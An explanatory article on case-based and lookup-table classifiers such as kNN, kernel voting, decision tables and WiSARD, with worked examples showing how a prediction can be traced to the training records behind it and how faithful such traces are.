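# Case-based and lookup-table classifiers: tracing a prediction to the training examples behind it

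## What does it mean to trace a prediction to stored examples?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a new case to one of several categories, such as sorting an email into spam or ordinary mail. Most classifiers learn from training examples, which are past cases whose correct category, or label, someone has already recorded. Case-based and lookup-table classifiers keep these examples after training and use them to work out every new answer, so a user can get a list of the actual records behind an answer. Researchers offer that list as an explanation of the answer.

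### Features, distances and a small example

A program compares cases through their features, the measured properties that describe each one. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) works through a synthetic dataset for diagnosing Covid-19 in which every patient has two features, lung capacity and the level of carbon monoxide (CO) in exhaled breath. With two features, each patient is a point on a flat chart, and a distance is a number for how far apart two such points lie. A simple distance adds up the differences, one feature at a time. For a new patient with a lung capacity of 4.71 and a CO level of 6.09, the five closest training examples are these:

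| Stored patient | Distance from the new patient | Lung capacity | CO level | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.72 | 6.09 | No Covid |
| 2 | 0.02 | 4.70 | 6.08 | No Covid |
| 3 | 0.13 | 4.83 | 6.08 | No Covid |
| 4 | 0.14 | 4.76 | 6.00 | No Covid |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.57 | 6.00 | Covid |

Patient 3, for instance, differs from the new patient by 0.12 in lung capacity and 0.01 in CO level, for a total of 0.13. The last row does not quite fit this rule, since its features give 0.23, but that patient comes fifth either way. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier gives a new case the majority label of the k training examples closest to it. Here k is 5, and four of the five neighbours are labelled No Covid, so the classifier correctly predicts No Covid.

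The choice of distance can change which training examples count as nearest. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers 2nd Edition (with Python examples)*, give the points A = (1,1), B = (5,1) and C = (4,4). If we add up the differences between coordinates, B is 4 from A and C is 6 from A. If we cube the differences, add them and take the cube root, B is still 4 from A but C is only 3.78 away. A classifier that uses only the single nearest example would therefore base its prediction for A on B with the first distance and on C with the second.

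### Keeping the examples or discarding them

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, would use the same Covid patients' records only during training, to find two weights and a constant. To make a prediction, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to the constant, and converts the total into a probability. Every patient's record influences the three numbers, but nobody can recover the individual records from them.

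Aha, in *The Omnipresence of Case-Based Reasoning in Science and Application*, calls methods of this sort eager because they compile the data into an abstraction before any request arrives. A purely lazy method waits for a request, answers it by combining the stored data, and then discards its intermediate results. By this definition kNN is lazy, while a program that turns its data into a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the features) is eager. Lazy learning takes less computation in training but more for each answer. Because the cases are still stored, the program can also display the ones it retrieved, which Aha calls "precedent explanations." The distinction is less sharp in practice. Aha found few machine-learning researchers working with purely lazy methods, which waste memory and computing time, and many working on ways to cache information in advance.

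One of the two main ways to get an answer from stored examples is to compare the new case with them and base the answer on the most similar. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) give the example of a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier with similar important symptoms, and who uses that patient's diagnosis and treatment for the new patient.

The other way is to read the answer from a table. A baker might keep a notebook with one page for every combination of weekday and weather, and record on the matching page each evening whether the bread sold out. On a wet Tuesday, the baker turns to the page for wet Tuesdays and predicts the outcome that most entries there show. The weekday and weather determine the page, so the baker doesn't need to measure how similar one day is to another. An empty page gives no answer unless the baker has a fallback, such as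 the most common outcome in the whole notebook. A lookup-table classifier similarly turns an input into one or more table addresses and decides from what was stored there during training. The baker can trace a decision to particular days if the entries are dated, but not if each page holds only a running tally.

The term "case-based" comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence research that Aamodt and Plaza trace to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding. They name CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built in Schank's group at Yale University, as the first system that might count as a case-based reasoner. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning* gives the usual description of the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.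 The physician retrieves the earlier patient, reuses the diagnosis, revises it if the treatment fails, and retains the new case for next time. A kNN classifier performs only the first two steps, retrieving neighbours and reusing their labels. Because its categories are fixed, it has nothing to adapt. Aamodt and Plaza expect a typical case to have richer content than a row of feature values with a class attached. They class methods that use such rows as "instance-based reasoning", which makes up for its lack of background knowledge with a large number of examples. Aha credits the simple kNN classifier to Fix and Hodges, who worked in pattern recognition well before case-based reasoning existed as a field.

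### The trace and its weights

A stored record is a labeled training example that the classifier keeps and can show. The trace of a prediction is the list of stored records used to compute it, with their weights, if any. For the new Covid patient, the trace is the five rows of the table, including Patient 5, even though that record counted against the result.

Example attribution makes this exact. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, define it as an assignment of weights to the training examples such that the weighted sum of the labels equals the prediction:

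prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here n is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the label of example i and wᵢ is its weight. Each label is a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for No Covid and (0, 1) for Covid, so that labels can be weighted and added. In a plain kNN vote, each of the k neighbours has weight 1/k and every other training example has weight zero. The five patients give ⅕ × (4, 1) = (0.8, 0.2), or 80% for No Covid. The classifier outputs the category with the larger share, in this case No Covid. Other voting rules give closer neighbours more weight but use the same form of sum.

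Dong and colleagues contrast example attribution with the more common feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the features so that their contributions add up to it. Feature attribution would credit part of a prediction to lung capacity and part to carbon monoxide, while example attribution would credit it to stored patients. Example attribution is most useful when individual features mean little to a reader, as with the pixels of a photograph.

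Eager models, like lazy ones, can have exact example attributions. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, works one out for random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees. Each tree sends a new case down its branches to an endpoint, or leaf, and the training examples that ended up in the same leaf supply that tree's answer. The weight of a training example is its share of the leaf, averaged over all the trees. In a forest of two trees, an example that is one of four in the first leaf and absent from the second has a weight of (¼ + 0)/2 = ⅛. Anyone who still has the training set can compute these weights, and Boström checked that they reproduce the ordinary forest's predictions.

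An exact list of training examples can still be too long to read. Boström trained forests to sort about 4,200 chemical compounds into two classes. With 100 trees, the average prediction drew on 566 training examples. With 1,500 trees, it drew on 2,050, while accuracy hardly changed (0.789 against 0.791). Boström concedes that hundreds of examples may be as hard to interpret as hundreds of tree paths, and proposes changing how the prediction is made. The program keeps only the examples with the largest weights, rescales those weights to add up to one, and predicts from them alone. The shorter list is exact because the new prediction uses no other examples. In Boström's tests, this substantially cut the number of examples without reducing predictive performance, and sometimes improved it.

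### Built-in and post hoc explanations

A list of similar examples can look like a trace without being one. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a user study in which people judged loan requests with the help of a model's predictions. One group also saw the three training examples closest to the current request, along with the model's predictions for those three loans. The search for these examples resembles the first step of kNN, but it was separate from the model, and the paper notes that explanations of this type do not usually give direct insight into how a model reached its output.

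This kind of explanation is post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the prediction, which did not use it. A built-in explanation consists of material that the prediction did use. One way to tell them apart is to remove a record from the store. In a kNN classifier, the next-closest record takes its place and the program recounts the vote, perhaps with the same result. In the loan study, removing a record from the search would have changed the display but not the prediction.

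Post hoc methods can be much more refined than a similarity search. Influence functions, for example, estimate how strongly each training example affected a trained neural network. Su, Li and Lease (2023) still class them as post hoc in *Wrapper Boxes*, because they produce an estimate and the network doesn't look up the examples when it predicts.

In a hybrid system, a neural network's encoder turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers for comparison, called an embedding, and a separate model uses the embedding to make the prediction. Su and colleagues replace a trained network's final layer in this way with a kNN vote or another classic model. The vote can be traced directly to stored examples, but Su and colleagues state that this trace does not explain the original network, whose predictions can differ. Dong and colleagues build nearly the same system for images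 and go further, claiming that the retrieved pictures offer some insight into how the original network classifies. The pictures may well show which images the encoder treats as similar, but they cannot show how the original final layer would have classified the input, because the hybrid does not use that layer, so Su and colleagues' narrower claim is safer.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that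 case. They therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, because an explanation that approximates a model always loses something.

The faithfulness of a list of training examples depends largely on whether it includes every record the model used for the prediction. Su and colleagues compare n, the number of training examples the model uses, with m, the number the user sees. If m equals n, the explanation is fully faithful, though a large n can overwhelm the reader. Showing fewer examples makes the list simpler but less faithful. Having the model use fewer examples keeps the list both short and faithful but may reduce accuracy. A shortened list can even contradict the prediction. Suppose the model takes a majority vote among five records, and three have the predicted label but the two closest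 have the other one. A user who sees only those two will see only evidence against the prediction.

Su and colleagues take the term from *IAEval* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which defines it more strictly. There, a list is complete only if the remaining training data cannot support the prediction. The five Covid patients could easily fail that test, because the next five neighbours might also have the label No Covid. A trace can therefore include every record that supported a prediction but omit many others that could have supported it. Gu and colleagues also call a list sufficient if a model trained on it alone makes the same prediction as one trained on all the data. Sufficiency is the easier standard to meet. On a set of film reviews, one of the post hoc methods they tested scored 99% for sufficiency and 69.5% for completeness.

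### The claim of interpretability

Case-based models have a reputation for being interpretable because, as Su and colleagues write, each decision "is determined by a known set of training examples" that one can show directly to users. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call kNN interpretable for the same reason. They argue that the nearest training examples fully determine a kNN prediction, with no approximation, in response to the objection that neighbours explain one prediction at a time and so do no better than post hoc methods. Cunningham and Delany are more guarded, saying that kNN can be very effective where someone needs an explanation, if analysing the neighbours provides a useful one.

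The argument conflates two claims, that the listed records determine the decision and that showing them lets a person understand it. The first holds for the vote itself, since anyone can recompute 80% from the five patients. But a distance measure, and often an encoder, must first select those five from all the others. The second claim is about readers, so no property of the algorithm can settle it.

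Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherent interpretability" as a claim until someone has proved it. Their example is attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight some words of a text more than others. Researchers considered these inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a case-based design. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* studies networks that justify each decision by pointing to prototypes, here typical parts of training images, and shows that these explanations are sometimes misleading.

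## How does a nearest-neighbour vote name the records behind it?

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier puts the features on a common scale, measures the distance from the new case to every stored record, keeps the k closest records, and counts their labels. Tracing a prediction to those k records takes no extra work, because the program already needs them for the count. But its designers make choices at each step, and most of these choices can change which records the trace lists or which answer those records support.

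### Measuring the distance

Raw distances depend on the units of the features. *Importance of Feature Scaling*, a page in the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses data in which the feature proline runs from 0 to 1,000 and the feature hue from 1 to 10. Without scaling, differences in proline make up most of every distance, and two records can count as neighbours even if their hues are very different. Cunningham and Delany avoid this by rescaling every numeric feature to run from 0 to 1. They then multiply each difference by a weight for its feature and, as in the Covid example, add them up. For a category such as type of housing, the difference is 0 if the cases match and 1 if they don't. In the simplest version every feature has the same weight, but designers can set the weights by hand or have a program learn the distance from data.

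Suppose a lender keeps five past loan applications, each with two features on a common scale, such as income and the amount requested. A new applicant has the values (3, 3). The stored records are A (2, 3), B (3, 5), C (6, 3), D (3, 7) and E (8, 3). Each differs from the new applicant in only one feature, so their distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The lender approved A and D and refused the other three.

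### Three ways to count the votes

With k = 3, the trace contains A, B and C. In a plain vote each has a weight of 1/3, and the classifier refuses the loan by two votes to one.

Inverse-distance voting gives each neighbour a vote of 1/d, where d is its distance from the new case. A's vote is 1, B's is 1/2 and C's is 1/3, for a total of 11/6. Dividing each vote by that total gives weights that add up to one. A's vote for approval has 6/11 of the weight, about 54.5%, so the classifier approves the loan. Cunningham and Delany also allow votes of 1/dᵖ, where a larger p further reduces the influence of distant neighbours. With p = 2, approval has 36/49 of the weight, about 73.5%.

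A kernel average drops k altogether and can give every stored record some weight. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, present the standard version, which Nadaraya and Watson proposed separately in 1964:

prediction = [K(d₁/h)y₁ + … + K(dₙ/h)yₙ] / [K(d₁/h) + … + K(dₙ/h)]

Here dᵢ is the distance to record i, and yᵢ is its label (1 for approve, 0 for refuse). The kernel K turns a distance into a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the score falls as distance grows. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(s) = exp(−s²/2). The classifier approves if the result is at least one half. With h = 2, the result for the five records is 0.511, so the classifier narrowly approves.

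| Stored record | Label | Distance | Plain vote, k = 3 | Inverse distance, k = 3 | Gaussian kernel, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | 1 | 33.3% | 54.5% | 44.3% |
| B | Refuse | 2 | 33.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| C | Refuse | 3 | 33.3% | 18.2% | 16.3% |
| D | Approve | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6.8% |
| E | Refuse | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.2% |
| **Share for approval** | | | **33.3%** | **54.5%** | **51.1%** |

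A, B and C thus support refusal under one rule and approval under another. The three names alone aren't enough to recompute the answer, so a trace has to include the weights and the voting rule. If an applicant was approved by an inverse-distance vote and saw only the names and labels, they would see two refusals and one approval, and might reasonably suspect a mistake.

Accuracy may give little reason to prefer one voting rule over another. *DW-KNN* (Pathak, K and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules on benchmark datasets that included census incomes, credit risks and wines. Plain voting averaged 89.86% accuracy and inverse-distance voting 89.83%. Two rules can have the same overall accuracy and still disagree about individual applicants, as they do here.

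DW-KNN uses five neighbours, but it also scores each one by how many of its own ten nearest neighbours share its label, so that a mislabelled record counts for less. The computation therefore uses the labels of up to 50 further records, which a list of the five neighbours would leave out.

Unlike a short list, a trace from the Gaussian kernel includes every stored record, because the weights never reach zero. That is harmless with five records, but with 50,000 a reader would need a cut-off, and the shortened list would be exact only if the classifier used the same cut-off, as Boström's forests did. The bandwidth can also change the prediction. At h = 3, the distant records gain weight and the share for approval falls to 45%, so the same five records support a refusal.

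### How many neighbours to keep

The choice of k decides how long the list is, and it can also decide the answer:

| k | Trace | Plain vote | Inverse-distance share for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Approve, 1–0 | 100% |
| 2 | A, B | Tie, 1–1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | A, B, C | Refuse, 2–1 | 54.5% |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | Tie, 2–2 | 60.0% |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | Refuse, 3–2 | 54.7% |

With k = 5, the plain vote includes every stored record, so every applicant gets the same trace and the same refusal, whatever their income.

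Chen and Shah describe how k can be too small or too large. Two applicants with identical features may have had different outcomes, so if k is too small, one odd record can swing the result. If k is too large, the list includes records so far away that their labels are a poor guide to the new case. To estimate the probability of a label to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, k must be at least on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/δ) and at most on the order of nP, where n is the number of stored records and P is the probability that a random case falls close enough to the new one to be informative. How close it must be depends on how fast the label's probability changes as the features change, which is hard to measure in real data.

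The lower limit makes it hard to keep an explanation short. For an error of 0.1, 1/ε² is 100, and halving the error takes about four times as many neighbours. Choosing a label is easier than estimating its probability, because the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of one half. Three or five records may therefore be enough to get the label right, but their vote share is at best a rough guide to how likely that label is, so two votes out of three do not reliably indicate a 67% chance.

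Builders often choose k by testing several values on held-back data and keeping the most accurate. Pathak and colleagues found that their method did best with k between 5 and 11, which gives a list short enough to read. But choosing k for accuracy does not guarantee a list that a person can use.

### How scaling changes the list

Suppose the lender counts the amount requested in units twice as large, which halves every difference in that feature but changes nothing about the applicants. B is now at distance 1 and D at distance 2, while A and C stay at 1 and 3. The three nearest records are A, B and D, and the plain vote is two to one for approving the loan.

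In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) estimate how strongly each feature affects a model's prediction near the case in question, then weight the features accordingly before they search for a past case to show. In their two-feature illustration, giving more weight to one feature makes a different record the nearest.

It can also happen by accident. Rescaling a feature to run from 0 to 1 means dividing by the range of its values among the stored records. One stored application for an enormous loan would stretch that range and shrink the differences between all the other amounts. That application would help determine which records appear in a trace, even though it might never appear in one itself.

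Irrelevant features do similar damage. Cunningham and Delany warn that such features can influence the search as much as features that predict the label. They also point out that cases look more alike on average as the number of features grows. The nearest record may then be only slightly nearer than many others, so a small change to the distance measure can replace much of the list.

### Ties

Two stored records can be equally far from the new case when only one place is left on the list. According to scikit-learn's documentation, if neighbours k and k + 1 are at the same distance but have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data. Sorting the same file differently could then change both the trace and the prediction. Chen and Shah assign each stored record a random priority to break such ties. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Distance-Based Classifiers* (2021) defines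 the neighbourhood to include every tied record, so a list of "k neighbours" can have more than k entries. That rule seems the best of the three for a trace because it never omits a record that is as close as one it lists.

Exact ties are common when the features are whole numbers. In *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Classify and Explain Hardware Trojans*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2024) studied hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits that an attacker slips into a chip's design before manufacture. They described each logic gate, the basic building block of a chip, by five whole numbers, such as how many steps separate it from the nearest output of the chip. For one trojan gate, 11 stored gates had exactly the same five values, and another 205 shared a single set of values one step away. The program listed all 253 gates that had any of the four nearest sets of values.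 A list of five gates would have left out six of the 11 exact matches, even though all 11 had identical features.

That program could still tell the 11 matches apart because the store kept each gate's circuit, line number and name, which the classifier did not use. Without these details, the trace would have been 11 identical rows of numbers, and an engineer could not have looked up any of the gates in the original designs.

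The vote can also be tied, as it is for the loan at k = 4. Chen and Shah break such ties in favour of label 1, so the answer depends on whether the programmer used 1 for approve or for refuse. Pathak and colleagues pick the class with the lower average distance, but A and D average 2.5 and so do B and C, so their rule then chooses at random. An odd k prevents tied plain votes when there are two classes, but it doesn't prevent ties in distance.

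### Unusual cases

A kNN classifier always finds k neighbours, however far away they are. For example, an applicant at (30, 30) would be far from every record in the lender's store. The three nearest records, by the sum of the differences in the two features, are E at distance 49, D at 50 and C at 51. The plain vote is two to one against the loan, the same as for the ordinary applicant at (3, 3).

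Inverse-distance voting does not show how far away the neighbours are, because it divides each weight by the total. The three distances here are almost equal, so each record gets close to a third of the weight, and refusal gets about 67%. A trace therefore needs the distances as well as the weights.

Chen and Shah explain that more data may not solve this, because most training examples come from regions where cases are common. A query in a sparse region will probably have distant neighbours even when the training set is large. Those neighbours' labels are informative only if the probability of each label changes very slowly over that distance.

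One remedy is to allow the classifier to return no answer. Chen and Shah note that Alhazen's *Book of Optics*, from the early 11th century, described recognition by the single most similar remembered example, with an option to reject an object that was too different from all of them. A modern equivalent counts only records within a fixed radius, but the builder has to decide what the classifier outputs when no records fall within it. In Chen and Shah's version, the default is label 0. If 0 means refuse, the applicant at (30, 30) is refused without any records behind the decision.

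### Agreement with the neighbours

A January 2026 follow-up to the 2024 hardware-trojan work used 56,959 gates from 30 circuits and retrieved the five nearest stored gates for each test gate. It weighted each neighbour by 1/(d + 1)², where d is the neighbour's distance, and measured "correspondence", the share of the total weight that belongs to neighbours with the predicted label. Correspondence averaged 96.51%. This figure measures how strongly the neighbours agree with the prediction, so it isn't evidence that the prediction is correct.

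The study describes the source of its predictions in two ways. Its account of the method says the five neighbours decide by majority vote. If so, correspondence compares the prediction with the same labels that determined it. Most of the neighbours have the winning label, so agreement must be high on average. Even if every label were a coin flip, the winning label would average 3.44 of the five votes, or 69%, while the predictions would be right only half the time.

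The rarity of trojans, about one for every 157 harmless gates in the test set, pushes the figure up further. If the trojan labels were assigned to gates at random, nearly every group of five neighbours would be entirely harmless. The average correspondence would be about 99.4%, higher than the study's own figure, even though the classifier would find almost no trojans.

In its results, however, the study attributes the predictions to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and uses the neighbours only to explain them. If so, the neighbours would be a post hoc explanation, and 96.51% would measure the agreement between two methods trained on the same gates. Arithmetic alone would not guarantee a high score in that case, but the imbalance would still favour one, because both methods label almost every gate harmless.

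On either reading, the figure is a poor guide to whether the predictions were correct. XGBoost flagged 104 gates in the test set, of which 50 were trojans and 54 false alarms, and it missed another 22 trojans. When the researchers held back each family of circuits in turn and trained on the others, XGBoost found fewer than 5% of the trojans. A search for the five nearest neighbours would still have returned five stored gates for every trojan that XGBoost missed.

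In the 2024 study, one trojan gate had exactly the same five feature values as 57 stored gates, all of them harmless. The program classified it as harmless, with a correspondence of 57.8%. The score was that low only because Whitten and colleagues gave each stored trojan roughly 260 times the weight of a harmless gate, to make up for the rarity of trojans, and one trojan was a single step away. The 2026 formula has no such weighting. With five neighbours from the same store, it would have used five exact matches, all harmless, and given the wrong answer a correspondence of 100%.

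## Can a lookup table name the records that filled it?

Each address in a lookup table points to a cell, and what training stored in the cells determines whether anyone can name the records behind a prediction. A cell may hold a list of records, a count, a single bit, or a number that thousands of training steps have adjusted.

### One address for the whole input

Kohavi's *The Power of Decision Tables* defines one of the simplest lookup-table classifiers. The table has a schema, which is the set of features used for lookup, and a body of labelled training records. The program finds the stored records that match the new case on every feature in the schema and returns their majority label. If no records match, it returns the majority label of the whole table.

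When the schema includes every feature, a prediction can be traced exactly to the stored records that match the new case. If three records match, each has a weight of 1/3, and no distance measure is needed to pick them. But the table is useless for unseen inputs because, as Kohavi points out, it always predicts the majority label when none of the test cases occurred in training. The Monk1 benchmark is an extreme example, with 62 training examples of each label and no duplicates. If we hold out one example and predict its label from the other 123, that label is in the minority, 61 to 62, so the table predicts the wrong one. This happens for every example, so the estimated accuracy is 0%.

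One remedy is to drop some features from the address so that different records can share a cell. Kohavi's program searches for the set of features with the best estimated accuracy. On Monk1 it classified all 432 test cases correctly, compared with 75.7% for C4.5, a standard decision-tree program. A prediction then rests on every stored record that matches the new case on the chosen features, regardless of the others. The definition of the table includes the records themselves, but Kohavi's implementation keeps only a count of each label in each cell, which is enough to compute the vote but not to identify the records behind it.

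A leaf of a decision tree is also a kind of table cell. The results of the tree's tests form the address, and the training records that reach the leaf fill the cell. Kohavi tried tables after seeing trees whose leaves covered almost every combination of the features they used. A program can keep the list of records at each leaf, and Boström's weights for random forests come from such lists.

### Splitting the address

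Another remedy uses the whole input but splits it into several short addresses. Bledsoe and Browning introduced this method in 1959 to recognise printed characters, as *Solving the Conjugacy Decision Problem via Machine Learning* (2017) recounts. Its best-known descendant is WiSARD (Wilkie, Stonham and Aleksander's Recognition Device). It appeared in 1981 and went on sale in 1984, according to *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (Susskind, Arora and colleagues, 2022). Researchers call such systems weightless neural networks because they look answers up in memory instead of multiplying inputs by weights.

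The input to WiSARD is a row of bits, such as the black and white pixels of an image. A fixed, roughly random mapping divides the bits into groups of n, and each group is an address in its own memory of 2ⁿ cells. Each class has its own set of these memories, called a discriminator. All cells start at 0, and each training record sets the addressed cell to 1 in every memory of its own class's discriminator. To classify a new case, the program sends it to every discriminator, counts how many of the addressed cells in each hold a 1, and picks the class with the highest count.

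A single memory for the whole input would be the same as the simple table. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, it would need 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, and Susskind and colleagues add that changing one pixel would make a familiar image unrecognisable.

Suppose each input has six bits, which the program splits into three pairs in their original order. There are two training records for class X and two for class Y:

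| Record | Class | Bits | Address in memory 1 | Address in memory 2 | Address in memory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | X | 110010 | 11 | 00 | 10 |
| x2 | X | 100110 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| y1 | Y | 001101 | 00 | 11 | 01 |
| y2 | Y | 011001 | 01 | 10 | 01 |
| Query | ? | 110110 | 11 | 01 | 10 |

The query addresses three cells in each discriminator. All three hold a 1 in X's discriminator and a 0 in Y's, so the query scores 3 for X and 0 for Y, and the classifier predicts X.

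### A prediction without a single precedent

The query has the highest possible score for X, but it equals no stored record. The hit in memory 1 comes from x1, the hit in memory 2 comes from x2, and both records addressed the cell hit in memory 3. A physician who asked for the earlier patient behind this prediction would get two patients, each of whom only partly matches the new one.

This recombination is how WiSARD generalises. *ULEEN* (2023) explains that a new input may match no whole training example even though many of its parts appeared in training examples. In the six-bit example, X's memories give a full score to four inputs (two choices in memory 1, two in memory 2 and one in memory 3), but only two of them are stored records.

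A nearest-neighbour trace consists of whole records, each at a known distance from the new case. WiSARD doesn't guarantee this. In a system with 100 memories, a new case could get a perfect score from 100 different records that each match it in one group and differ from it in the other 99.

The size of the groups controls how far this can go. Susskind and colleagues note that small groups help the model generalise, while large groups make it more specialised. The same four records and the same query give these scores:

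| Bits per group | Number of memories | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With six bits per group, the whole input is one address again, and the classifier has no basis for choosing a class. With one bit per group, even the records of Y produce two hits, so all four records belong in the trace. Larger groups bring the trace closer to a list of real precedents, but if the groups are too large, most queries match nothing.

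### What a cell leaves out

The memories do not store the sources of each hit, which so far we have read from the list of training records. Training class X on x1 changed the cell at address 10 in memory 3 from 0 to 1. Training on x2, which had the same address, changed nothing because the cell already held a 1. The finished cell shows that at least one X record had these two bits, but not which record or how many.

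Some versions of WiSARD replace each bit with a counter. The cell at address 10 would then hold a 2, which is more informative but still anonymous. Suppose class X had trained on two different records, 110110 and 100010:

| Training records for X | Memory 1 | Memory 2 | Memory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110010 and 100110 | 10 once, 11 once | 00 once, 01 once | 10 twice |
| 110110 and 100010 | 10 once, 11 once | 00 once, 01 once | 10 twice |

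Every counter is the same in both cases, but the query 110110 is a training record only in the second. Someone who has only the memories therefore can't tell whether the classifier was trained on this exact input.

Counters do make it possible to remove a record. Lima Filho, Guarisa and colleagues (2020) describe *wisardpkg*, a software library whose "untrain" function subtracts a record's contributions from the cells it addressed. The user has to supply the record, or at least the positions it accessed. The library cannot work backwards from a cell's count to the records that contributed to it.

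### Keeping a list of records in each cell

The missing information would be easy to keep. What follows is a construction, not a feature of the standard WiSARD design. Each cell holds a list of record identifiers in place of a bit, and each training record adds its identifier to one cell in every memory. A cell counts as a hit if its list is not empty, so the scores and predictions stay exactly as they were. For the query, the program would read these lists in X's discriminator:

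| Cell | Records in the list | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 1, address 11 | x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory 2, address 01 | x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory 3, address 10 | x1, x2 | ½ | ½ |
| **Total** | | **1½** | **1½** |

The credits add up to the score of 3. Dividing them by 3 gives each record a weight of one half, and the weighted sum of the labels assigns the whole prediction to X. That meets the definition of example attribution, but the equal split in memory 3 is a convention. The credits would also add up to 3 if x1 received all the credit for that cell because it came first.

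If we remove x1, only the cell in memory 1 becomes empty, because x2 is still on the list in memory 3. The score falls from 3 to 2. Removing x2 instead also lowers the score to 2. Removing the records one at a time therefore accounts for two of the three hits, and neither removal changes the prediction. A trace should list the records for each cell separately, because a single total per record doesn't show which hits depend on one record alone.

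A program could also do without the lists if it kept the training records and the mapping of bits to memories. For each query, it would check which records share an address with that query. This is slower but gives the same trace.

*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes a lookup table whose entries could be traced to specific training images. The table classifies images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. An encoder turns each photograph into tokens that reflect its content, and each token has its own entry in the table. To fill an entry, an AI model looks at five training images that contain the token, names the object in each, and tallies the classes. The table reaches 96.1% accuracy without using the dataset's labels. Ordinary training on the same tokens needs only 100 labels to reach about the same accuracy, so the paper attributes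 the result to the encoder. Anyone who kept the five images for each token could show which ones filled an entry, although their labels would be the AI model's own judgements. That record would not explain why the encoder gave a photograph those tokens.

### Full memories and bleaching

As WiSARD trains, more and more of its memory cells hold a 1, which weakens both its accuracy and any trace. Coutinho, Carneiro and colleagues (2014) explain in *Extracting rules from DRASiW's "mental images"* that a large or noisy training set can saturate the memories, so that two or more classes tie at the maximum score. França, De Gregorio and colleagues point out in *Advances in Weightless Neural Systems* that small memories fill up first. A memory with two-bit addresses has only four cells. If 1,000 records train one class, each cell has 250 records on average, and a list of them would be of little use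 to a reader.

The usual way to break a tie between classes in WiSARD is to use an extension called DRASiW, which records how many times training wrote to each cell. A procedure called bleaching then ignores every cell with a count of b or less, starting with b = 1, and recalculates the scores. If the tie remains, it raises b and tries again.

Suppose the six-bit example has one more training record, y3, which has the label Y and the same bits as the query, 110110. Y now scores 3, the same as X. The three addressed cells have counts of 1, 1 and 1 in Y's discriminator, and 1, 1 and 2 in X's. Once bleaching removes the cells with a count of 1, X has one hit left and Y has none, so the classifier predicts X.

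The only stored record that exactly matches the query, y3, has the label Y, and bleaching has discarded its evidence. Discarding it is sensible if y3 is a labelling mistake but harmful if it is a rare, genuine case. A trace that listed only the surviving cell would show x1 and x2 and omit y3. An informative trace would also have to include the threshold and the cells that bleaching removed.

Other versions differ in ways that affect a trace. Susskind and colleagues choose one threshold after training and convert every counter to a 0 or a 1, which saves memory but discards the counts. The library that Lima Filho and colleagues describe picks one of the tied classes at random if the threshold passes the largest count without breaking the tie, so no stored record explains the choice. The 2017 paper on the conjugacy problem describes a more cautious rule, under which a classifier with no clear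 maximum "is said to reserve decision" and gives no class.

The counts can also improve accuracy. In *Improving the DRASiW performance by exploiting its own "Mental Images"*, Coda, De Gregorio and colleagues (2023) tested two faster kinds of bleaching on 12 datasets. One only chose its thresholds more cleverly, and its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was almost the same as with standard bleaching. The other also used a second score when the first was nearly tied, and it improved F1 by 8.4% on average. The second score is the sum of the counts in the addressed cells divided by the number of training records in the class.

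The second score for X in the original example is (1 + 1 + 2)/2 = 2, because a stored X record shares, on average, two of its three groups with the query. Each record contributes the number of groups it shares, so there is no need to decide how to split the credit for a cell. The calculation resembles the kernel average, with similarity measured by the number of shared groups. With record lists, it would give a more natural trace than the original hit count.

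### What "mental images" show

DRASiW can also turn its counters into a picture of each class, which its developers call a "mental image", by mapping the counts back to the positions of the input bits. For class X in the original example, the result is 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, since both records have a 1 in the first position, one has a 1 in the second, and so on. For a class of images, such as handwritten sevens, the result is a greyscale image in which darker pixels were black in more of the training images.

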